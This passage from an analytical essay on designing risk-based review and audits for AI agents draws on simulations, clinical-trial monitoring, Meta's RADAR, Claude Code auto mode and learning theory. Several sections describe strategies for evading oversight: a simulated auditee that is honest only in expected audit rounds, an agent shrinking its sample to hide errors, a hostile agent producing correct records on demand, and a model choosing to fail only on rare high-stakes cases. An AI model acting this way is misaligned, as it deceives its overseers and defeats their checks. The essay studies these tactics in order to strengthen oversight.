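Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure about its system to an auditor in 12 successive rounds. The rounds represent the six-month reporting cycle that the EU's Digital Services Act sets for very large platforms. The true figure drifts at random, and the company chooses what to report and how many people the report covers. Apart from honest reporting, the benchmark has five strategies:

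- *Delay* gives the figure from two rounds earlier.
- *Drift* adds five percentage points to the truth.
- *Cherry-pick* draws five noisy estimates and gives the highest, like a company that shops for a favourable definition.
- *Attrition* waits until the true figure is below 40%, then covers 100 people instead of 1,000 and adds five points.
- *OffAuditDrift* gives the truth in rounds when the company expects an audit and adds five points in the others.

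In an audited round, the auditor learns the truth and flags the report if the gap is larger than sampling error would explain. For a figure near 50%, that means a gap of more than 3.1 points with 1,000 people, or 9.8 points with 100. There are five audit policies:

- *One-shot* audits a single fixed round.
- *Periodic* audits every third round.
- *Scheduled-random* audits four random rounds, but the company knows which ones.
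- *Min-sample floor* follows the periodic schedule and also flags any report that covers fewer than 500 people.
- *Suspicion-escalation* starts with two scheduled audits. If one finds a gap of more than four points, it audits every later round.

The table compares Drift with OffAuditDrift. "Exposure" is the size of the gap multiplied by the number of people covered, summed over the rounds without an audit. A five-point gap in a report on 1,000 people adds 50.

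| Policy | Drift: rounds before detection | Drift: exposure | OffAuditDrift: rounds before detection | OffAuditDrift: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 5.0 | 550 | never | 550 |
| Periodic | 2.0 | 400 | never | 400 |
| Scheduled-random | 1.3 | 400 | never | 400 |
| Min-sample floor | 2.0 | 400 | never | 400 |
| Suspicion-escalation | 4.0 | 200 | never | 500 |

Against Drift, escalation halves exposure compared with periodic audits because it audits every round after the first detection. Against OffAuditDrift, it does worse than periodic audits. The auditor escalates only after observing a gap, and the company is honest in both scheduled rounds. The auditor sees a perfect record and never adds a third audit, while the company misreports in the other ten rounds. The periodic policy schedules four audits from the start, which leaves eight rounds for misreporting.

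Attrition avoids detection in a different way. When the true figure began at 30%, low enough to trigger the strategy in every round, all three fixed schedules audited some of the misleading reports. They flagged none, because a five-point gap is within sampling error for 100 people. Escalation increased its audits from two to eight in response to the raw gap, but it couldn't flag the reports either. The sample-size floor caught Attrition at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that had fewer than 500 people to report on. An agent in the claims office could do something similar to Attrition by marking difficult claims as outside its remit, so that its error rate covers only the easy ones.

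More audits also mean more false alarms. When an honest company's reports contained ordinary sampling noise, the periodic policy flagged at least one of its four audited reports in 16.5% of runs. A stricter threshold reduced this to 4%, but detecting Cherry-pick then took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7.

### Keeping the schedule private

Burnat and Davidson then kept the random schedule secret and tried two simple replacements for OffAuditDrift. The auditor detected both in all 30 runs. Detection took 1.3 rounds on average when the company misreported in every round, and 2.1 rounds when it guessed a schedule and was honest only in the rounds it expected to be audited. With four audits in 12 rounds, a guess has a 1 in 495 chance of matching the real schedule exactly.

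Keeping the audit schedule secret helps much less against a company that rarely lies. Four secret audits miss a company that misreports in one round of its choice two-thirds of the time, and one that misreports in three rounds about a quarter of the time. Secrecy also left the exposure from constant misreporting at 400, because the simulated company keeps misreporting after the auditor detects it.

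All the data are simulated, and Burnat and Davidson chose several settings to make each kind of gaming appear. The benchmark gives neither side any payoffs, so it can't show which strategy would be most profitable, and it doesn't solve for an equilibrium. Neither side learns from experience, and the company faces no penalty when the auditor finds a gap. The auditor also sees the truth without error. The results show which audit rules fail against particular strategies, but not how often real companies use those strategies.

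The simplest fix for the claims office is to make the initial audits random and secret. Suppose it reviews 1% of claims this way and switches to full review after finding an error. An agent that misbehaves whenever review is light would cost the office about $400,000 before the first discovery, the same as any lasting fault under a 1% check. If the office then kept full review permanently, the losses would stop.

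But permanent full review would penalize an honest agent. If the agent's error rate is 0.5%, the 1% check finds an error about once every 20,000 claims, so the office would probably lose its savings within the first few months. If the office instead returned to the 1% check after 100 correct decisions, it would be using Dodge's plan again, and a hostile agent that could tell which phase it was in could get almost half of all claims wrong without review. The office could follow *MIL-STD-1916* and require someone to find and correct the cause of an error before it relaxes review, because a hostile agent can produce 100 correct decisions whenever it needs them without revealing what caused the error.

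## Measured results of risk-based review in practice

Most of the savings described so far come from proofs, simulations or arithmetic, but some organisations have also matched checking to risk in their daily work. Clinical trials provide the strongest evidence, because researchers have randomly assigned hospitals to heavier or lighter checking.

### Checking the records of clinical trials

In a clinical trial, staff at each hospital or clinic (a "site") copy patients' details onto forms for the sponsor, the organisation that runs the trial. *Source data verification* means comparing those forms with the original medical notes, usually during a visit by the sponsor's monitor. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* describes how these visits became standard in the 1990s, after international guidance and some high-profile frauds, and how many trials aimed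 to check all of their data. According to *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, sponsors traditionally did this regardless of the study's risk, at high cost and with limited benefit to data quality.

Regulators have since asked for more selective monitoring. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration advised sponsors to concentrate on the data and procedures that matter most, and to use central checks for odd patterns in incoming data more often. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common standards for drug regulators, called for a risk-based approach in 2016. In its 2025 guideline, E6(R3), it asks sponsors to base the extent and type of monitoring on the risks they have identified. In *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British academic trial units, every unit that responded assessed risk when planning its monitoring and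 still made site visits.

Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, tested whether lighter checking lets more problems through. Their study, ADAMON, covered 213 sites in 11 academic trials. Half the sites, chosen at random, got extensive monitoring, in which monitors verified all the data for every patient. The rest got a version that depended on risk:

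| | Intermediate-risk trial, site with problems | Intermediate-risk trial, site without problems | Low-risk trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of visits | At least three a year | At least one a year | One in total |
| Patients whose key data monitors verify | At least 50% | At least 20% | At least 20% |
| One patient verified in full | Yes | Yes | No |

This scheme uses both the difficulty predicted before a trial and the difficulty revealed during it. The researchers rated each trial's risk in advance. In intermediate-risk trials, a monitor then judged each site after its first one or two patients. Central checks could also trigger an extra visit.

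Independent auditors who didn't know which kind of monitoring each site had received later examined the files of 1,618 patients. They looked for uncorrected major violations, such as a missing date on a consent form or an ignored dosing rule. They found at least one for 64% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59% under risk-adapted monitoring. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the gap was close to zero. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site as risk-adapted monitoring, and 5.2 times as much in the low-risk trials.

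That doesn't prove the two approaches are equally good. ADAMON was a *non-inferiority* study, which tests only whether the cheaper approach is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Brosteanu and colleagues chose a margin that would have allowed the share of patients with a violation to rise from 7% to 12%. Violations were far more common than they expected, and at the rate they found, the same margin would have allowed a rise from 64% to about 77%. The actual result was tighter than that, since with 95% confidence, extensive monitoring could have lowered the share by at most 8.2 percentage points. A French study, OPTIMON, set out to make a similar comparison. Its registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies*, describes a randomised non-inferiority trial with a planned 1,800 patients. The trial's main measure, according to MedPath,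 is the share of patient files without a severe error.

The extra checking achieved so little partly because many violations were beyond repair when the monitor arrived. A monitor can ask for a missing form but can't go back and take a blood test that a doctor skipped. Monitoring didn't prevent new violations either, since later patients at a site had about as many as earlier ones. Brosteanu and colleagues blame many of the violations on complicated or ambiguous trial rules, and checking a sample of patients is enough to reveal a rule that nobody can follow. In both groups, monitors found problems with just over 60% of the patients they checked in full.

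ADAMON therefore offers the claims office only limited reassurance. A reviewer who opens a claim before payment can correct it, so skipping a review may let through an error that someone could have fixed. There is some weak evidence of this in ADAMON too. Auditors found 50 serious adverse events, such as a patient's hospitalisation, that sites had never reported among 863 audited patients under risk-adapted monitoring, compared with 23 among 755 under extensive monitoring. The rate was nearly twice as high under risk-adapted monitoring, although these counts don't adjust for differences between trials. ADAMON also left out high-risk trials, where even the risk-adapted approach requires nearly full monitoring.

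Central monitoring may replace some of the checking once done on site visits. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites evidence that central statistical monitoring improves several measures of data quality.

### Code changes that skip human review

At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that got a review within 24 hours fell. The company responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how it handles changes from the company's AI coding agent:

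1. It excludes sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law.
2. It checks the record of the set of instructions that produced the change. Over the previous 60 days, changes from those instructions must have caused no production incidents and few reversals.
3. A machine-learning model scores the risk of the change. For instructions with a strong record, the safest 50% of changes qualify. For others, only the safest 20% do.
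4. A language model reads the change, and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part of it is safe.
5. The change goes into the codebase after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails any of these checks goes to a human reviewer. RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and put 332,000 of them into the codebase. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate was one-fiftieth as high.

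Those ratios mostly reflect how well RADAR picks safe changes and don't measure what human review would have added. In an example from Adams and colleagues, Meta's risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even if human review has no effect on either. Experts who examined the incidents concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, which is better evidence, although it is a judgement made in hindsight. Meta could measure the effect of human review directly by sending a random 1% of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers, which would have meant about 3,300 reviews so far.

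Meta also relaxed its risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety did not decline, but they give reversal and incident rates for the whole period, not separately for the months before and after the change.

Amazon's video service freezes all code changes, however safe, to avoid outages during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) presents a model that could replace this blanket rule. It catches 83% of risky changes on average across two datasets, so about one in six would still pass as safe. The number of lines in a change was a poor guide to its risk, and the complexity of the code was a much better one.

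Review often declines without anyone planning it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that the number of proposed changes roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

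For every 100 changes before the order, there were 310 later. The number that got a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved twice as many others without comment. Careful review grew only with the number of reviewers, while the amount of code grew much faster.

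Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, which He et al. treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they add that this measure would miss incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company did not use measured difficulty to choose which reviews to drop, at least until it began letting AI reviewers approve some changes late in the study, so its experience is weak evidence on whether a risk-based rule would work.

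*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code for AI research and found that humans continued to review about 80% of ordinary changes, but less than 30% of changes from "fleet operators", the contributors who automate the most. Humans had reviewed only about 50% of this group's changes before coding agents arrived, so automation doesn't explain the whole gap.

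### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. The newer "auto mode" asks much less often. The agent can read files and edit the user's project freely. For riskier actions, a fast AI classifier screens each one, and a slower classifier reasons about those the first one flags. If the system blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user.

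On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, adding the slower check to the fast classifier cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it also raised the share let through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the combination could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic says auto mode may be worse than carefully approving every action by hand.

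Few people seem to review permission requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, and each saw one permission request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding human review to the classifier would hardly have helped, because the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

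Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain some of that drop, but people who reach 50 requests may also be the ones who click fastest. The testers also worked in a special test environment and might have been more careful with their own code, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Still, its records from ordinary use are consistent with these results, since 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

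A reviewer who misses most errors changes the economics of review. So far, a $200 review has always revealed the truth. If reviewers catch only a share $s$ of the errors in front of them, a review pays for itself when

$$s \times p \times 4000 > 200, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{5\%}{s}.$$

If reviewers caught errors at the testers' average rate of 13.6%, review would be worthwhile only if the agent were wrong on more than 37% of claims. At a catch rate of 5%, review would never be worthwhile. A claims reviewer who spends $200 of time on a file will catch more errors than someone clicking through permission requests, but the office can't assume the reviewer will catch them all.

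### Reviewers who expect few errors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve correct work get out of practice at doing it and lose track of what the system is doing. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system becomes able to do more on its own. The AI can also get worse if developers train it on users' approvals, because it may learn to produce confident summaries that a tired person will accept.

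Interviews suggest that people reduce their effort partly on purpose. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked AI output less closely when the stakes seemed low or when they trusted the system, though some realized only later that they had stopped paying attention. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) paid less attention as permission requests became familiar, while another became more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents.

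Checking less carefully can be the right choice when errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible reviewer should look. Suppose a piece of work contains an error with probability $q$, and finding an error takes $\kappa$ minutes on average. A reviewer who looks for $V$ minutes then has a chance $e^{-V/\kappa}$ of missing it. If a missed error costs $c$ minutes of later work and a repair costs $R$, the expected total cost is

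$$V + q\left(R + (c - R)\,e^{-V/\kappa}\right).$$

This is lowest when

$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \quad \text{where } q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}.$$

If the share of work containing errors is below $q^\dagger$, the reviewer shouldn't check at all. With $\kappa$ at 5 minutes, $R$ at 10 and $c$ at 600, $q^\dagger$ is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each piece of work if 10% contain errors, and about 4 minutes if 2% do. In both cases, the share of work with a missed error is exactly $q^\dagger$. A more accurate AI therefore shortens review but doesn't reduce the share of finished work with errors until the AI's own error rate falls below $q^\dagger$ and checking stops.

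These results depend on the reviewer knowing the true error rate. A reviewer who still does some checking but believes the rate is a tenth of its true value misses ten times as many errors as one who knows the true rate. Those errors waste much more time than the reduced checking saves, for a net loss of about 33 minutes per piece of work. Believing the rate is ten times too high wastes only about 7 minutes. An office that isn't sure of its agent's error rate should therefore let its reviewers overestimate it.

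Lijo then tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs. Each brief had nine figures, and some briefs contained one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the true values one at a time. Its instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so looking up all nine figures was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. In 120 reviews where the stated error rate was accurate, the reviewer looked up either none of the figures or all nine 96% of the time. When told that the rate was 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked all nine figures in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more it checked all nine every time.

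The reviewer had apparently calculated the trade-off only for a full check and ignored partial checks. A single look-up caught 32% of errors. At a 2% error rate, it would have taken 3 minutes and saved an average of 3.8 minutes.

Telling the reviewer the wrong error rate did more damage. When 30% of the briefs contained an error but the reviewer was told 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs still had a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, none did. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a figure that exposed it, so the difference came entirely from checking less. The experiment used one model with the costs written into its instructions. People may behave differently, and probably wouldn't switch so sharply between checking everything and checking nothing.

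An adaptive rule can therefore weaken review in two ways. After a good record, the office reviews fewer claims, and reviewers who know about the record may check each one less carefully. If the share of claims reviewed falls from 100% to 10%, and the share of errors caught in those claims falls from 100% to 32%, the office goes from catching every error to catching about 3% of them.

Worse, the errors that reviewers miss make the agent look more accurate than it is. Suppose the office uses Dodge's plan, with 10% sampling after 100 correct decisions in a row, and the agent gets 5% of claims wrong. If reviewers catch every error they see, the office reviews 95% of claims, and the errors that get through cost about $1 million a year. If reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors they see, the agent's error rate appears to be 1%. The office then reviews only 23% of claims, and the errors that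 get through cost about $19 million a year. The plan's limit on missed errors no longer holds, because the office reduces its reviews based on an error rate that is too low.

### Testing the reviewers

The simplest precaution is to keep the agent's record from the people who review its work. Warning them about the record may not be enough. When Lijo told the AI reviewer to treat the stated 3% as unverified, it wrote in 26 of 40 reviews that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. In research on AI code reviewers that Lijo cites, removing misleading information restored their ability to find faults, but warning them about it did not.

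The office could also require a minimum amount of work in each review, such as one phone call to a garage or one comparison with the original policy. Asking reviewers to make fewer, larger decisions might help too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, although plans may deserve rejection more often.

The office can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting claims it knows are wrong, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. In the Dodge example, suppose the office plants 100 errors and reviewers catch 20. The apparent error rate of 1% then implies a true rate of about 5%, or between 3.5% and 8% after allowing for chance. The test costs $20,000. Approving the planted command had no effect in Anthropic's experiment, and the office would need a similar safeguard to avoid paying fictitious claims.

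*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planted errors too, and suggests that a reviewer who misses them should take a break, change tasks or get more training. It also proposes watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It gives no measurements of how much these steps would help. It also warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

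Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 0.5% and the office does 10,000 reviews. If the office added about 1,060 planted errors, it could truthfully tell reviewers that 10% of the files they see contain a mistake, the level at which Lijo's reviewer always checked everything. This would add $211,000 to the $2 million review bill. It is unclear whether human reviewers would respond as strongly.

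The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Lijo's reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which a brief gave another company's figure, which also left a duplicate figure in the brief, but 44% to 67% of the other kinds. An office that planted only the easiest kind would greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

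## Tasks where one mistake cannot be undone

Each uncaught error in the claims office has cost $4,000 so far, and the office could recover the cost of 50 errors by skipping 1,000 reviews. But suppose the insurer also lets the agent decide requests for urgent surgery, and a patient dies after it wrongly refuses one. Savings from skipped reviews can't undo that death, even if the agent makes only one such mistake in 100,000 decisions.

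When a mistake cannot be undone, an adaptive rule that learns from errors reacts too late. If reviewers check a random 1% of decisions, an average of 99 errors get through before they find one. Reviewers can prevent the first wrong refusal only by checking the decision before it takes effect, and an adaptive rule cuts back those checks when no errors have appeared.

A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If reviewers check 10,000 random decisions and find no errors, the office can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it could still make about 30 errors a year if it makes 100,000 decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists a related research problem, which is how to estimate the chance of dangerous behaviour that is too rare to measure by random sampling.

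### Multiplying the chances

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, propose a model for tasks like this. In each round the agent sees a case and chooses an action. Let $\mu_t$ be its chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product

$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T.$$

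Small risks add up quickly over many decisions. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and each is 99.99% safe, the chance of a year without catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000. Raising that chance to 99% requires an average risk of about 1 in 10 million per decision.

The agent can ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in that case. In the claims office, this might be a doctor who charges $200 a question. Regret is now the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. This total must tend to zero as runs get longer, whereas with recoverable errors it is enough for the average regret per round to do so. The agent should also become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of cases on which it asks for help tends to zero.

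The mentor's answers are the agent's only feedback. A round that passes without catastrophe doesn't reveal how likely one was.

### Ask constantly or fail

In general, no agent can both ask for help rarely and reliably avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of cases on which an agent asks its mentor for help tends to zero, there are problems where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

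To see why, suppose 100,000 cases are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, which is divided into 2,000 sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 4,000 in the middle. The mentor knows the result of every coin toss, but an answer about one section doesn't help predict which action is safe in the next.

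Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 1,000 sections remain unexplored, and about 50,000 cases fall in them. The agent guesses wrong on about 25,000 of these, and each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 8,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-25{,}000/8{,}000}$, or 4%, although no single action is riskier than 1 in 4,000.

Asking more questions helps the agent, but an opponent can respond with narrower sections. If the agent asks about 10% of cases and the opponent uses 20,000 sections, the agent has about a 73% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it asks about 0.1% and the opponent uses 200 sections, the chance is practically zero.

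### Asking about unfamiliar cases

The agent can meet both goals if two further assumptions hold. One is that the mentor's behaviour is *learnable*, meaning that it follows one of a known set of rules that an ordinary online learner could learn if errors were harmless. A cutoff on a severity score qualifies if the patients' scores don't cluster too tightly, but behaviour determined by thousands of independent coin tosses does not.

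The mentor's answers must also carry over to similar cases, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in case $x$, then for any other case $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))\right| \le G\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

where $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between the cases and $G$ is a constant. In other words, if an action was right for one patient, it is at most slightly more dangerous than the right action for a very similar patient.

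The algorithm combines Hedge with a check for unfamiliar cases:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor about the case and reduce the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, draw a rule at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
3. Among the earlier unfamiliar cases, find the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If it is further away than a set distance $r$, ask the mentor, follow the answer and remember it.
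5. If it is close enough, take the recommended action.

Hedge limits how many times the agent departs from what the mentor would have done, and the distance check limits the added risk each time to $G \times r$. The total added risk is therefore at most the number of departures times $G \times r$. For longer runs the algorithm uses a smaller $r$, chosen so that this total tends to zero while the agent asks questions in a shrinking share of cases.

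Difficulty here means distance from the nearest precedent, which the agent can measure before anyone is harmed. If a patient were unlike any earlier one and all 100 rulebooks called for refusal, selective sampling would almost never trigger a review, while this algorithm would trigger one unless the mentor had already refused a similar patient.

### A small example

Plaut and colleagues give a simpler algorithm, with explicit constants, for cases that can be described by a single number. Suppose the office receives 100,000 surgery requests, each with a severity score from 0 to 1. The doctor operates on patients whose scores are above a cutoff the agent doesn't know, and makes the others wait. Delay and needless surgery can both kill, and a wrong choice adds a risk of death equal to the distance between the patient's score and the cutoff, so $G$ is 1.

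The agent divides the scale into 1,000 sections. It asks the doctor about the first patient in each section and copies the answer for the rest. If a section receives more than 100 patients, the agent splits it in half and asks again where needed.

Only the section that contains the cutoff can lead to a wrong choice. If each section gets 100 patients and the cutoff lies in the middle of one, the agent treats about 50 patients wrongly. Their average added risk is 1 in 4,000, so the total added risk for the year is about 1.2%.

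| Sections | Questions if patients are evenly spread | Cost | Added risk over the year | Proven limit for any sequence of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $200,000 | 1.2% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | $1 million | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | $2 million | 0.01% | 0.4% |

Asking five times as many questions reduces the risk about 25-fold, because the critical section has a fifth as many patients and those patients are five times closer to the cutoff. The proven limits allow for patients arriving in the worst possible order, in which case the agent might also need up to five times as many questions as there are sections.

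### What the guarantee needs

Local generalization fails when a tiny difference between cases matters a great deal. If a patient's cover lapses at midnight, requests at 11:59 and 12:01 look nearly identical but may need opposite answers. Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalization the guarantee is impossible even for a simple mentor, because one wrong action could mean certain catastrophe, and an agent that asks about a vanishing share of cases can't avoid every mistake. The office could avoid the midnight problem by describing cases differently, for example by recording whether the policy was in force, but someone would have to know in advance that this mattered.

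The algorithm needs accurate distances between cases, but it doesn't need $G$ or the full description of each case. Having those distances amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor. If the doctor's own decisions would probably cause a death during the year, an agent that matches the doctor is not safe either. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no nearly safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

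### When one decision changes the next

So far the agent's choices haven't affected which cases come later. In a long injury case they do, since a patient who misses rehabilitation in March may have fewer options in September. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to sequences of decisions in which some steps are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. The agent now has to earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster.

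Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. In some earlier theories, an agent's success depends only on how well it acts in the situations it reaches. By that standard, an agent that enters Hell succeeds, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards.

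The agent's shortfall in reward is provably at most $T+1$ times its regret in the catastrophe model. If that regret tends to zero, the average shortfall per decision does too. The proof relies on the agent never seeing its payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the catastrophe bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The "payoff" can then be defined as the chance of moving into any particular set of situations, and the bound shows that the agent's path stays close to the mentor's.

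The number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of cases and $n$ is the number of measurements that describe each case. If we ignore constants, an agent with one measurement per case asks about roughly 6% of 100,000 cases. With ten measurements, it asks about 59%, and it must see $10^{22}$ cases before the share falls to 10%. An insurance file contains far more than ten relevant facts, so the theorem shows that self-sufficiency is possible but doesn't guarantee that the agent will save the office any work. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent a set of past mentor decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions.

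### Golden Handcuffs

An agent that imitates its mentor may miss better strategies. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that instead pursues reward directly and hands control to the mentor when it expects poor rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of $-B$ is also possible, where $B$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it expects that a new scheme could improve its rewards only slightly but might reduce them to $-B$.

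Suppose the agent thinks there is a chance $q$ that the future will bring $-B$ forever. Its expected value, averaged over future rewards, is then at most

$$(1-q) \times 1 + q \times (-B) = 1 - (B+1)\,q.$$

The agent hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value is $-1$ or lower, which must happen once the chance of disaster, $q$, reaches $2/(B+1)$. If $B$ is 999, a 0.2% chance is enough. The mentor only has to know one safe action and needn't recognize every dangerous one.

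The agent's starting beliefs cover every environment that a computer program could simulate, including ones where a particular new event triggers disaster. The simpler the event is to describe, the more weight these environments get. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $B$ is at least $2^{K+C}$, for a fixed constant $C$, the agent will never trigger an event that a $K$-bit program can recognize unless a mentor has triggered it first. Recognizing "the agent has changed its own payment limit" might take a fairly short program. Recognizing a slow build-up of subtly biased refusals would take a longer one, and each extra bit doubles the $B$ required.

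A larger $B$ also makes the agent hand control to the mentor more often, although the expected number of these safety handovers stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. Most of the mentor's work comes from random handovers, which let the agent learn strategies it would otherwise miss. These random handovers become rarer only slowly. If the agent plans about ten steps ahead, the published schedule still has the mentor in control about 30% of the time after 100,000 steps.

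The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never reach results that its mentors can't. It is also a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Failures in chosen places

Many guarantees for AI training would allow a small share of failures. In its research agenda, UK AISI expects learning theory to guarantee at best a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$, even if researchers solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Standard theory treats these failures as randomly scattered across cases, but in the worst case for safety, a capable model can choose which cases it fails on.

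Suppose the guarantee allows an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.1%, or 100 failures in 100,000 decisions, and ten of the 100,000 decisions could do irreparable harm. If the failures are random, there is about a 1% chance that at least one falls on those ten. But a model that chooses when to fail can fail on all ten and nowhere else. Its error rate is then 0.01%, a tenth of what the guarantee allows, and a random check of 1% of decisions has less than a 10% chance of including any of the failures.

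UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single one decides the outcome. This works well against random failures. If three independent answers each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a majority is wrong about three times in a million. But averaging gives little protection against deliberate failures, because copies of a model that all detect the same opportunity will fail together.

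The debate-based safety case by Buhl and colleagues avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by keeping the agent in a low-stakes setting. For high-stakes settings, UK AISI treats getting from bounds on training error to worst-case guarantees as a separate problem, and looks to interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, for help.

Human judges can also make mistakes on the questions that decide the answer. In a discussion of the agenda, a member of the UK AISI team proposed assuming that people are wrong on an unknown share $\varepsilon$ of questions. The result of the debate would then be "uncertain" whenever someone could reverse the answer by choosing which questions people get wrong. With 99 medical records and a 2% error rate, the judge could be wrong about one record, which is enough to overturn a claim supported by 50 records but not one supported by 66.

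### Weighting review by stakes

Chow's rule already takes stakes into account. Suppose decision $i$ is wrong with probability $p_i$, an uncaught error does $h_i$ dollars of harm, and a review costs $c_i$ dollars. If reviewers catch every error, the office should review the decision when $p_i h_i$ is greater than $c_i$. If the budget cannot cover all of these reviews, the office should start with the decisions that have the highest $p_i h_i / c_i$, the expected harm prevented per dollar of review.

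| Decision | Chance of error | Harm from an error | Expected harm | Worth a $200 review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen claim | 2% | $400 | $8 | No |
| Hail-damage claim | 0.3% | $4,000 | $12 | No |
| Back-injury claim | 15% | $4,000 | $600 | Yes |
| Urgent surgery request | 0.01% | $10 million | $1,000 | Yes |

The surgery requests have the strongest case for review, but a rule based only on error rates would review them last because their error rate is the lowest. The $10 million figure is an assumed value for a life.

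The office also has to estimate $p_i$, and for rare errors the estimate is poor. After $n$ random reviews without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. To be safe, the office can use that upper limit in place of $p_i$ and skip review only when

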